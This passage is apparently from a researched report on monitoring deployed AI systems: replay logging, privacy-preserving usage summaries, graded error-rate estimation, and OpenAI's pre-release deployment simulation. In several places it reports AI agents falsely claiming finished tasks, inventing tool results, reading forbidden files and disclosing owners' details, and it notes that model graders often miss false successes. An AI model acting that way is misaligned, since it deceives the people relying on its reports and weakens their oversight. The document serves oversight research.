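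*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) notes that ordinary provenance can record that one task used another's output, but that explaining why the work took a particular path may also require the exact input to the model, its confidence, and the rule that turned its output into an action. For example, if the assistant produces a fraud score and a separate program sends every claim above 0.6 to investigation, lowering the threshold to 0.5 changes which claims are investigated without changing the model. Provenance does not establish that a document is true, however, since even a forged estimate can have a complete and accurate record of its history.

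### Running a recorded case again

When an agent makes a mistake, developers want to reproduce it, but a second run rarely follows the same path. The model may produce a different output, and the databases it queries may have changed. Record-and-replay logging addresses this by storing what happened at each point where a second run could diverge.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes one such tool. Developers mark every point at which the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. At each point, Chronicle stores the input, the output, and details such as the model version. In a full replay, it supplies every stored output in turn and reproduces the run without calling the model. In a cut-point replay, it supplies some of the stored outputs and runs the remaining steps live with new code.

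In one test incident, an agent that should have sold about $1,000 worth of shares sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The developers add a limit to the trading tool. A cut-point replay passes the model's original order to the new tool, and the test succeeds if the tool rejects it. A full replay could not check the repair because it would never run the new code.

Chawla and Koul made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools in six incidents. Cut-point tests caught every alteration that let the original unsafe action through, while tests that took every output from the record caught none. Recording added 23 microseconds per step, which is negligible compared with a model call. But the researchers built the short incidents themselves and used a simple program in place of the model. The results therefore support the mechanism but don't show how well it works on a long, messy case.

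Several things escape this kind of replay:

- A tool may depend on something outside its recorded input, such as a clock or a database.
- The record contains a tool's answer but not its side effects. Running a deletion tool live can delete a real file, so developers have to point it at a protected copy.
- If a developer forgets to mark a call, it runs live during the replay and may return something new.
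- Chronicle does not capture tool calls that run in parallel.

The record also has no answers to questions the agent did not ask the first time. For example, a changed assistant might ask the woman whether her family has somewhere to sleep. This becomes a serious problem when developers run old conversations through a new model.

Many logs do not contain enough for any replay. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) finds that none of five existing formats keeps the content needed to resend an agent's requests word for word. It releases 10,056 sessions in a format that keeps this content, including complete messages, tool definitions and settings. Recording software can also destroy evidence. In Khatchadourian's study, the software rewrote the logs of the cases most worth inspecting, those in which the decision had changed between runs, and left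 the tool results empty.

### The National Academies' recording architecture

Based on material from NVIDIA, the National Academies committee described a whole system for military AI built around the record. It starts with instrumented platforms, aircraft or other equipment that capture both the model's behaviour and the sensor data it received. If a model that identifies vehicles starts to miss trucks under snow, engineers need the images as well as the wrong answers.

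The platform sends this material back to a training site in a form that software can use directly. There, labellers trained on the tools and that type of data mark what each image contains. Engineers retrain the model on the new images, test it under both the old and new conditions, and return it to service. They include the old conditions because learning to recognise snow-covered trucks may make the model worse at recognising dusty ones.

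Engineers generate synthetic sensor data when real cases are scarce or too difficult to collect. They often use a digital twin, a detailed computer model of a real object or place. With this data, they can prepare an AI system for a new enemy vehicle before any aircraft has photographed one. But a test on such images is only as reliable as the engineers' assumptions about the vehicle, and they need real recordings to check those assumptions.

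The committee pointed out that this affects purchasing. The Air Force has to include recording equipment in its requirements for the aircraft and sensors, since testers cannot recover data that the platform never captured. Engineers also need the same records for both retraining and testing, but if they train a model on a recorded case and then test it on that case, a good result may show only that the model has learned the answer.

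Commercial products are usually designed for a constant, fast connection to a data centre. Forward units often lack one, especially during a conflict, and the committee knew of no off-the-shelf product that met the Air Force's needs. The committee expected units to do some retraining and testing on site, with their own trained staff, and to send updated models back later. Two bases could then run different versions of the same system, and evaluators could pool the bases' results only if every record identified the version.

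### Saving only some cases

When storage or bandwidth is short, a system can save only the interesting cases. The committee reports that some self-driving systems save data when the AI and the human driver disagree. This leaves people less material to sort and finds useful training examples efficiently. But the car saves nothing if the AI and the driver both overlook a cyclist, because they do not disagree.

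The same policy at the insurer would give a badly distorted error rate. Suppose the assistant makes 400 ordinary errors on 20,000 claims. Handlers correct 300 of them and also overturn 200 decisions that were right. The insurer saves only these 500 disagreements. The assistant was wrong in 60% of the saved cases, although its true error rate is 2%. The 100 errors that handlers accepted are not saved.

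Trends can also mislead. If handlers get busier and catch only 200 of the 400 errors, disagreements fall from 500 to 400. The assistant has not changed and twice as many errors are reaching customers, but the insurer might conclude from the drop that the assistant has improved.

A better policy is to save every disagreement and a random share of everything else. If the insurer saved one in 50 of the other 19,500 claims, it would add 390 claims, including about two of the 100 accepted errors. If it also stored each claim's chance of selection, analysts could correct for the unequal sampling. Customer complaints can also be unrepresentative. A participant in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' paper warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

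### Isolated networks, personal data and divided records

Some military and government systems run on networks with no outside connection. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners are still asking how to monitor AI on them. If records cannot leave the network, the graders and their tools have to work inside it. Even on connected networks, the records of one case may be spread across several servers, so the insurer needs the claim number in every log to put them back together.

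Personal data are a problem in nearly every record. Chronicle removes secrets before it stores anything, which limits the harm from a leak, but removing details can make a case impossible to grade. If the insurer deletes every address, a grader can no longer tell that a house stood in a flooded valley. Giving each person an invented name and using it throughout the record preserves more of the case, though a rare illness or an unusual accident may still identify the customer.

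Keeping records longer increases privacy risk and cost. *Beyond Predictable Paths* refers to a six-month minimum for keeping logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests longer storage where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, even if none has happened yet.

When the insurer rents its model from a developer, neither company has the whole record. The developer knows what it changed in the model, while the insurer knows what the handlers did and how the claims turned out. Privacy law and promises to customers may prevent them from combining their records, and their contract has to specify which records each company can see.

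Anthropic faced this conflict when it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days with Claude Fable 5. It did so because some misuse becomes visible only across many sessions, but many customers in regulated industries found the 30-day retention hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced an alternative in September. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems search it for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings directly to the customer. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

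This arrangement solves a security problem, but the insurer would still have to evaluate its own assistant. The automated systems look for cyberattacks and stolen passwords, so they would not detect that a family had been put in the wrong queue. The insurer also cannot rely on the developer's copy of the data. Anthropic deletes such data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them, and the outcome of the kitchen fire took three months to emerge.

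### Summaries of use that nobody has to read conversations for

Chatbot developers want to know what people do with their chatbots, but they have good reasons not to let staff read millions of private conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic uses AI models to read them instead.

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions are to leave out private details.
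2. Software converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and groups similar answers.
3. The system discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group that still reveals private information.

Analysts see the summaries and the size of each group. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam, a pattern that is hard to see in any single conversation.

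The tool is now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) used it on 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.01% of US conversations asked whom or what to vote for. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies with the tool in spring 2026. They received only the summaries and counts, which made mistakes hard to catch. A badly worded question can put conversations into misleading groups, and nobody can read the originals to check. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the question's wording had produced misleading groups.

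The tool is better at discovering kinds of problems than at counting them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that, when asked what went wrong in a conversation, Claude will find a fault even where there was none. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. Anthropic therefore recommends fixed categories for counting and an explicit option for "nothing notable". The published accuracy figures cover conversation topics but not, Anthropic says, judgements of how the model behaved.

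The privacy protection has no mathematical guarantee. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the summaries that Anthropic planned to publish, and failed. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that layered protections of this kind can leak private information to an attacker, and they dispute that the Imperial audit ruled this out. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical.

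Google's researchers have built alternatives on differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the published result. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let *M* be the program that produces the summary. In the basic definition, for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. Programs provide this protection by adding random noise to what they compute.

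*Urania* (2025) applies the idea to chatbot conversations by extracting only keywords that several conversations share. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, describe a sequence of this kind that ends with a language model writing the summaries. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* adds secure hardware that hides individual data even from the company running the analysis, and outsiders can inspect which computations the system permits. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, give the technical design.

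These methods all protect people by hiding whatever is rare. An insurer could use one to notice hundreds of claims arriving on an unfamiliar form. But a serious error that harmed three families would probably never appear in a summary, so some authorised staff still have to read individual claims.

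## Estimating error rates from operational records

An operational record shows what the claims assistant did, but not whether it was right. The insurer can pay people to grade only a few hundred of each week's 20,000 claims, so it has to estimate the error rate for all of them from those few. This estimate can be wrong because of how the insurer chose which claims to grade, because the graders make mistakes, or because nobody yet knows how the claims turned out.

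### A random sample

In the simplest design, the insurer draws claims by lottery, so that every claim has the same chance of selection. Suppose the graders find 12 ordinary errors in 200 claims. The estimate for the whole week is then 6%, but a different draw of 200 might have contained 9 errors or 15. For a sample of *n* claims with an error rate of *p*, the usual 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

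The 95% confidence interval here runs from 2.7% to 9.3%, or from about 540 to 1,860 claims. If the insurer repeated the procedure every week, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate for their week. The formula is rough when the sample contains few errors. When it contains none, the formula gives an interval of zero width, so the insurer has to use the rule of three instead.

The width of the confidence interval around an estimated error rate depends on how many claims the graders check and hardly at all on how many the organisation receives. A sample of 200 gives nearly as precise an estimate for two million claims as for 20,000, so a large organisation can check a much smaller share of its claims than a small one and get similar precision. Halving the width takes four times as many grades.

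The sample also has to come from the outputs whose error rate the insurer wants to know. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) considers an organisation that releases some AI answers directly and sends the rest to experts. The organisation chooses a release rule by having experts grade the answers that each candidate rule would release, since the error rate among all answers may be quite different. Likewise, if the insurer wants the error rate that customers experience, it has to sample decisions after the handlers have dealt with them.

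### Grading more of the suspicious claims

When claims are sampled at random, graders spend most of their time on claims that are fine. In stratified sampling, the insurer divides the claims into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose a filter for large sums, missing documents or contradictory dates flags 1,000 of the week's 20,000 claims. The insurer sends the graders 250 flagged claims and 250 unflagged ones.

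| Stratum | Claims | Graded | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 250 | 100 | 40% | 400 |
| Unflagged | 19,000 | 250 | 5 | 2% | 380 |
| Total | 20,000 | 500 | 105 | 3.9% | 780 |

The estimate for all claims is 780/20,000, or 3.9%. Pooling the two samples would give 105/500, or 21%, because flagged claims make up half of the graded claims but only one in 20 of all claims. Weighting each graded claim by the inverse of its chance of selection prevents this mistake, so a flagged claim counts as four claims and an unflagged one as 76.

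To find the interval, the insurer adds the uncertainty from the two strata. If *W* is a stratum's share of all claims, the standard error is

√(*W*₁² *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *W*₂² *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

The figures above give a standard error of 0.86 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 2.2% to 5.6%. About 97% of the variance comes from the unflagged claims. One more error among the sampled unflagged claims would have raised the estimated number of wrong claims by 76, compared with four for one more error among the sampled flagged claims.

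This design is only slightly more precise than a simple random sample of 500. If the insurer cared only about the overall rate, it should have graded about 78 flagged claims and 422 unflagged ones, which would have narrowed the interval to between 2.5% and 5.3%. But its developers also need examples of errors to fix. The even split gave them 105, whereas a simple random sample would have given them about 20.

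The unflagged sample can also be used to estimate the filter's false negative rate, which is the share of all errors that the filter misses. This rate can be much higher than the share of unflagged records that contain an error. In the insurer's example, only 2% of the unflagged claims contain an error, but the filter misses 380 of the 780 errors, or 49%. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) confuses the two figures. It used a language model to find posts in which AI agents disclosed details about their owners, and people who checked 361 unflagged posts found six disclosures that the model had missed. The paper reports 6/361, or 1.7%, as the false negative rate, but this is the share of unflagged posts that contained a disclosure.

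### Model graders and their mistakes

A model grader can judge all 20,000 claims overnight, which removes the sampling problem, but it can misjudge claims. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note that evaluators commonly report the model's verdicts as if they were the truth, and show that this biases the score unless the model makes no errors.

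A model grader's sensitivity is the share of real errors that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct outputs that it passes. Suppose the insurer's model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, and it flags 1,000 of 20,000 claims, for a measured error rate of 5.0%. About 615 of the flagged claims are real errors and 385 are false alarms. The model also misses about 154 errors, so the true number of errors is about 769, or 3.8% of all claims.

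The general formula follows from the same bookkeeping. Let *e* be the true error rate, *r* the reported rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The reported rate consists of the errors that the model catches plus its false alarms:

*r* = *Se* × *e* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *e*)

Solving for *e* gives

*e* = (*r* + *Sp* − 1)/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. The uncorrected error rate can be too high or too low. For this model, it is too high when the true rate is below about 9%, because the model checks so many correct claims that its false alarms outnumber its missed errors. Above 9%, it is too low.

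The insurer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from claims that people have also graded. When errors are rare, small mistakes in these estimates can greatly change the corrected rate. It would be 2.6% if the specificity were 97%, and 5.1% if it were 99%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes this uncertainty in its results. The study used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made a similar point. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. The study then repeated the correction 10,000 times, redrawing the papers and both accuracy figures each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. It drew whole papers because comments on the same paper are related. The correction assumes that the model was equally accurate across all 65,704 pairs.

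With too few human grades, the correction can produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a model graded whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, its specificity was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The grader's error rate also varied from 2.3% on films to 21.8% on Amazon products, so a single correction for all catalogues would have been wrong for each one.

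A grader's accuracy can also depend on which model's outputs it is grading. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured grader quality by the denominator of the fraction, *Se* + *Sp* − 1. This is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses, and the closer it is to 0, the more a calibration mistake distorts the estimate. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its value was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Applying one model's calibration to both led to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse. The insurer would therefore have to check its grader again whenever it changes the assistant, even if the grader stays the same.

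### Combining many model grades with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference corrects a model's average error without separately estimating sensitivity and specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares it with the Rogan–Gladen correction.

Suppose the model grades all 20,000 claims, and people grade a random 500 of them and find 20 errors. The model flags 16 of those 20 and also 10 of the 480 correct claims, so it flags 5.2% of the sample, 1.2 points more than the 4.0% that people find. The model flags 5.0% of the other 19,500 claims. Subtracting 1.2 points gives an estimated error rate of 3.8% for those claims.

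In symbols, let *H* be the error rate that people found in their sample, *M*ₛ the model's rate on that sample, and *M*ᵣ its rate on the rest. The estimate is

*H* + λ(*M*ᵣ − *M*ₛ)

With λ = 1, this is the subtraction above. With λ = 0, the insurer uses only the human grades. A value in between gives the model's grades partial weight, and analysts choose the value that makes the interval narrowest. Using a poor model wastes effort, but *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the model is biased.

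The same 500 human grades give different intervals depending on how the insurer uses them.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model grades, uncorrected | 5.0% | 4.7% to 5.3% |
| Human grades alone | 4.0% | 2.3% to 5.7% |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 3.7% | 1.9% to 5.6% |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 3.8% | 2.3% to 5.3% |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.6 | 3.9% | 2.6% to 5.1% |

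The uncorrected model grades give by far the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong value. With the best λ, combining the model's grades with 500 human grades gives about the same precision as 900 human grades alone. This usefully reduces the human grading needed, though by much less than the 19,500 extra grades might suggest. Chen and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, and the two methods rank the same way in the table.

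In this example, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than the human grades alone. Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate a model must be for the correction to beat human grades alone. A model that recognises correct and incorrect outputs equally well must be right more than about 85% of the time if half of the outputs are wrong, which is the most favourable case, and more than about 97% of the time if 4% are wrong. None of the seven models they tried was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, but a small model was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring among the field's open questions, and these results suggest that the answer depends on the task and on how rare the errors are.

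Lee and colleagues still prefer the older Rogan–Gladen correction when the error rate has changed since people graded the sample. Suppose they graded it in July and the true rate doubled to 8% in August, so the sample no longer has the right mixture of good and bad claims. A model with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity would flag about 8.2% of August's claims as bad. Subtracting July's 1.2 points gives 7.0%, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 8.0%, as long as the model recognises good and bad claims as well as before. An insurer that grades a fresh random sample every week avoids the problem.

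The sample also has to stay random. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work on the method assumes that the sampling plan does not depend on earlier results. If a supervisor keeps sending graders more claims of whatever type failed the day before, the ordinary formula no longer applies, and analysts need a version that accounts for the changing chances of selection.

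### How well graders judge agents

Grading an agent is harder than grading a single answer because the grader has to follow what the agent did. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, notes that a run may take hundreds of steps and that the grader has to judge each step in light of the earlier ones.

Model graders do well on small, observable facts. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents on personal preferences, a model agreed with people on 95.7% of individual criteria. In *iOSWorld* (2026), which also tests phone agents, a model grader made no mistakes about whether the agent had tapped or swiped, but was wrong on 13% to 16% of criteria such as whether the agent had summarised something correctly. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found a similar divide for programming agents. Models agreed strongly with people on whether an agent had read a file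 it should have left alone, but struggled to judge whether it had followed its instructions throughout a long log.

The largest of these comparisons covers whole runs. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had people label 931 runs by phone agents as successes or failures, then tested six grading methods with five models each. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. Two people looking at the same run agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing it, so the best model graders were close to human consistency. A simple method that showed the model up to 48 screenshots did as well as more elaborate ones. One model was too strict and another too lenient, so replacing one with the other could change the reported error rate even if the agent stayed the same.

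Those accuracy figures also come from a set in which 47% of the runs were failures. A grader that correctly judges 90% of successful runs and 90% of failed runs would report an error rate of 13% for a system whose true rate is 4%, and almost three-quarters of the runs it flagged would be false alarms.

Graders have particular trouble when an agent says it has finished a task but hasn't. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 1,730 failed customer-service runs on a benchmark that checks the final state of a database. In 616 of them, the agent told the customer that the job was done. Advani tested five models as graders on a mixture of runs, using five sets of instructions, and also showed them the full task specification. No combination separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. The models gave too much weight to confident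 closing messages. Newer models have since overtaken all five, so the figure may not hold for current graders.

A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. It found four to eight times as many false successes as the best model grader when both raised the same number of flags. Such a classifier needs labelled examples from the same kind of work, but the insurer could use one as the filter in a stratified sample.

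A grader can also detect a fault that never reaches the reported rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 test conversations, the automatic check reported no failures, while people confirmed 23 distinct defects. No formula can correct a reported rate of zero, because there are no flags to reweight. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the grader wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned the basket or order confirmation, and the grader filed 113 of those under "brand voice" because its form offered only intent, brand voice and personalisation. The pass-or-fail check did not use the form and failed a conversation only for a crash or a broken fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues generated the conversations and favoured difficult situations, so the results don't give a failure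 rate for ordinary customers. But they show that the insurer has to test the whole path from the grader's observation to the published number.

### Checking the graders

To validate a model grader, the insurer needs people to grade the same cases independently. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled each of 100 agent runs without seeing the model's verdicts. They were given exactly the same information as the model, because otherwise a disagreement might mean only that an expert had seen a document the model had not. The form in the catalogue study showed the model's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls people towards agreement.

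Human labels can also be wrong, or can measure something other than what the model is checking. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), models checked whether answers were faithful to source documents. Researchers reviewed 25 cases where a model had flagged an answer that the reference label marked as clean, and found no genuine false alarms. In 22 cases the model had found a different real error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. If the researchers had accepted the labels, they would have underestimated the models' specificity, and their corrected error rate would have left out real errors.

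People also differ in how strictly they grade. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) analysed the scores of 2,611 job interviews that an AI agent had conducted for a recruitment firm. One reviewer scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than another on the overall quality index. Yet the stricter reviewer reported critical failures in 2.0% of interviews, against 5.0% for the other. They agreed on whether the video had frozen but not on whether a pause was too long. Because the stricter reviewer joined partway through, the average score stayed flat while the agent was improving.

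The firm could separate the reviewers' effect on the scores from the agent's only because both reviewers had scored interviews from the same batches. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer across all batches. They would treat a new version of a model grader like a new reviewer. The insurer could have two handlers grade the same 50 of each week's 500 claims and a third settle their disagreements.

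### Outcomes that arrive late

Even careful graders may not know the right answer when they grade. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, call the lack of a reliable source of correct answers one of the overarching difficulties in testing machine learning. At the insurer, later outcomes settle some questions, such as whether a claim was fraudulent.

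The claims that close first are usually the easy ones. Suppose 12,000 of a week's 20,000 claims close within a month, and 180 of them were in the wrong queue. The other 8,000 take up to six months to close and include 600 errors. The insurer would see an error rate of 1.5% after a month, but the final rate would be 3.9%. If it compared the recent week with an older one whose difficult claims had already closed, the assistant would seem to have improved.

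The insurer can reduce this distortion by grouping claims by the week they arrived and comparing them at the same age, for example after 90 days. It can also have handlers settle a random sample of the open claims early. Human grades supply a provisional estimate in the meantime, although in Zhang and Esposito's study a typical grade arrived about seven days after the interview. Once the outcomes are known, the insurer can compare them with the grades to find which kinds of claim its graders misjudge.

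However, an outcome does not always show whether the system made an error. The insurer paid the kitchen-fire claim in full, but that does not show whether the family should have had to wait in the queue for investigation. Complaints arrive sooner and cover such failures, but only some people complain. Zhang and Esposito found that support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. They took this as evidence that the interviews had improved, but did not use it to estimate the failure rate because users' willingness to complain might also have changed.

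### Outcomes that only some cases reveal

A system's decisions can prevent its operator from observing some outcomes. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it approves the loan, so it can count the bad loans its model approved but not the good customers its model rejected. An insurer checking claims for fraud has the opposite gap, because it learns nothing about the claims it pays without investigation and so cannot count the fraudulent ones its model missed.

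*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of low-quality items that its screening model misses. The model scores images and text that simpler systems cannot classify. Items with a high score go to human reviewers, and the rest pass automatically. Reviewers also audit a sample of the passed items, and the system records how likely each item was to be audited. In the estimate, an audited item that had a 2% chance of selection gets a weight of 50. By this measure, the model missed 13.2% of low-quality items, slightly less than its predecessor, and passed 42% of items without review, up from 20%. The weights also matter for retraining, because a model that learns only from reviewed items may reinforce its own errors.

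Suppose the insurer investigates the 1,000 claims that the assistant flags as suspicious and finds 200 frauds. The insurer cannot tell from these cases alone how many frauds the assistant missed, so it also investigates a random sample of 380 of the other 19,000 claims, or one in 50, and finds four frauds. Each sampled claim represents 50 claims, so the assistant missed an estimated 200 frauds and caught only about half of the total. This estimate is very uncertain because the sample contained only four frauds, and the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 510.

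Every claim needs some chance of being audited. If the insurer exempts all small claims to save money, weighting cannot account for any frauds among them. Very small chances also cause problems, because one audited claim that represents 5,000 others can dominate the estimate. Gao and colleagues limit the largest weights, which makes the estimate more stable but introduces some bias. The bank's equivalent of an audit is to approve a few randomly chosen loans that the model would have refused, and accept the losses.

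### What handlers' corrections are worth

Each time a handler changes one of the assistant's decisions, the insurer gets a free grade of that decision. These corrections arrive within days and show the developers where to look for problems. But they include only the errors that handlers noticed, and, as Richard and colleagues put it, oversight "cannot be assumed from the mere presence of an operator".

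Many calculations rely on an assumed figure for the accuracy of human review. *READY or Not* (2026) does this in studying rules for deciding which of an AI agent's cases should go to a person. Lowering the assumed accuracy from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases that needed review by 23 percentage points, to 76%. Of the 496 rules examined, 311 could qualify only by sending every case to a person. A company that has never measured its reviewers' accuracy could therefore be badly wrong about how much work it can safely automate.

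To estimate how many errors the assistant makes and how many the handlers miss, the insurer randomly selects 500 of the week's claims after the handlers have finished. Experienced colleagues review these claims without seeing the assistant's decision or the handler's. Suppose they find that the assistant made 20 errors and that the handlers corrected 12 of them. The assistant's error rate is then about 4%, the handlers catch about 60% of its errors, and 1.6% of all claims reach the customer with an error. That is about 320 claims a week, with a 95% interval from roughly 160 to 630. If the insurer had counted only the errors that handlers corrected, it would have estimated the assistant's error rate at 2.4%.

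The second review also finds correct decisions that a handler wrongly changed. Handlers shouldn't know in advance which claims the insurer will select for this review, or they may take more care with those.

Second reviewers miss errors as well. When two people independently checked 80 of the coffee-ordering conversations for defects, they reached the same verdict on 72. In seven of the other eight, one reviewer had found a real defect that the other had missed. Zhang and colleagues therefore regard a single reviewer's count as a minimum. The insurer can estimate how many errors its second reviewers miss by sending some of the 500 claims to a third person who doesn't see the others' verdicts.

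## Testing a new version on real cases before it acts

The insurer can tell from graded records how well its current claims assistant works. Before it switches to a new version, it also wants to know how well that version will work, preferably without affecting customers. It can test the new version on real cases in two ways. In replay, the insurer runs the new version on stored claims to see what it would have done. In shadow running, the new version receives live claims alongside the current one, and the insurer records its output without using it.

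### Replay and shadow running at the insurer

Suppose the developers finish a new version in September. A replay then has four steps.

1. The insurer draws a random sample of 2,000 claims from its operational records.
2. It restores each claim to the state in which the assistant first met it, with the policy, photographs and notes as they stood that day, and removes everything that came later.
3. The new version handles each claim. Its lookups return the stored answers, and any payment or letter it tries to send goes nowhere.
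4. Graders compare its decisions with those of the current version.

The last step takes less work than it might seem. If the two versions put 1,900 of the claims in the same queue, those claims add equally to both error rates, and only the other 100 can make one version better than the other. The graders read these 100 without knowing which version chose which queue. They find that only the new version was right in 60, only the current one in 25, and neither in 15. The new version's error rate is therefore lower by (60 − 25)/2,000, or 1.75 percentage points. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of claims that only one version got right, and *n* is the size of the sample, the 95% interval is roughly

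(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

Here it runs from 0.8 to 2.7 points. Grading a separate sample of 2,000 claims for each version would have taken 4,000 grades instead of 100. But the 100 grades do not measure either version's error rate, because nobody has looked for mistakes that both versions make.

Replaying an old claim can also reveal information that didn't exist when the claim was filed. If the assistant can search the web, a version that handles a June claim in September might find a report that police arrested the owner of the repair firm in August. Its decision would look wise, but only because it used information that no assistant could have had in June.

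In shadow running, the insurer sends each incoming claim to both the current version and the new one. The handler receives the current version's decision, while the new version's decision goes to a log that handlers cannot see. The new version can look things up, but the insurer blocks every action that would change something. One week produces 20,000 pairs of decisions on claims that no developer has seen.

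Neither method shows how people would respond to the new version. Customers never receive its questions, so the insurer has no answers to them. The insurer also can't learn whether a busy handler would have trusted a new label, or whether customers would start to describe every leak as a flood once they noticed that it pays urgent claims faster. To find out, the insurer has to give the new version some live work, as in a staged release, which hands over a small share at a time.

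### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI has tried replay on a far larger scale and checked its forecasts against what happened after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls the method deployment simulation and divides it into five steps.

1. Sample. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the model now in service. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
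2. Regenerate. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. Audit. An automated search goes through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Forecast. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the instructions for a model grader on each kind, and count the flags. The share of replies flagged is the forecast.
5. Check. After the release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

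Stopping after the new model's first reply avoids having to simulate the user's response. But the method cannot show anything that develops over several turns, and the old model wrote every earlier reply in the conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns brought no meaningful improvement.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, a period that covered the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They studied the versions of these models that reason before they answer. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details before the analysis. The researchers excluded conversations from business customers, OpenAI staff and OpenAI's programming products, as well as any with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining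 traffic.

They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern honesty and effort, such as inventing the result of a tool call or claiming to have finished work that the model has not done. GPT-5 Thinking did all the grading. A consistently overstrict grader would raise both the forecast and the later measurement, so it would have little effect on the comparison between them, but the rates themselves would still need correcting for the grader's errors.

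### How the forecasts turned out

The researchers compared their method with two simpler ones. The first is OpenAI's existing test, which uses real requests that made earlier models misbehave and covers nine of the categories. The second assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model.

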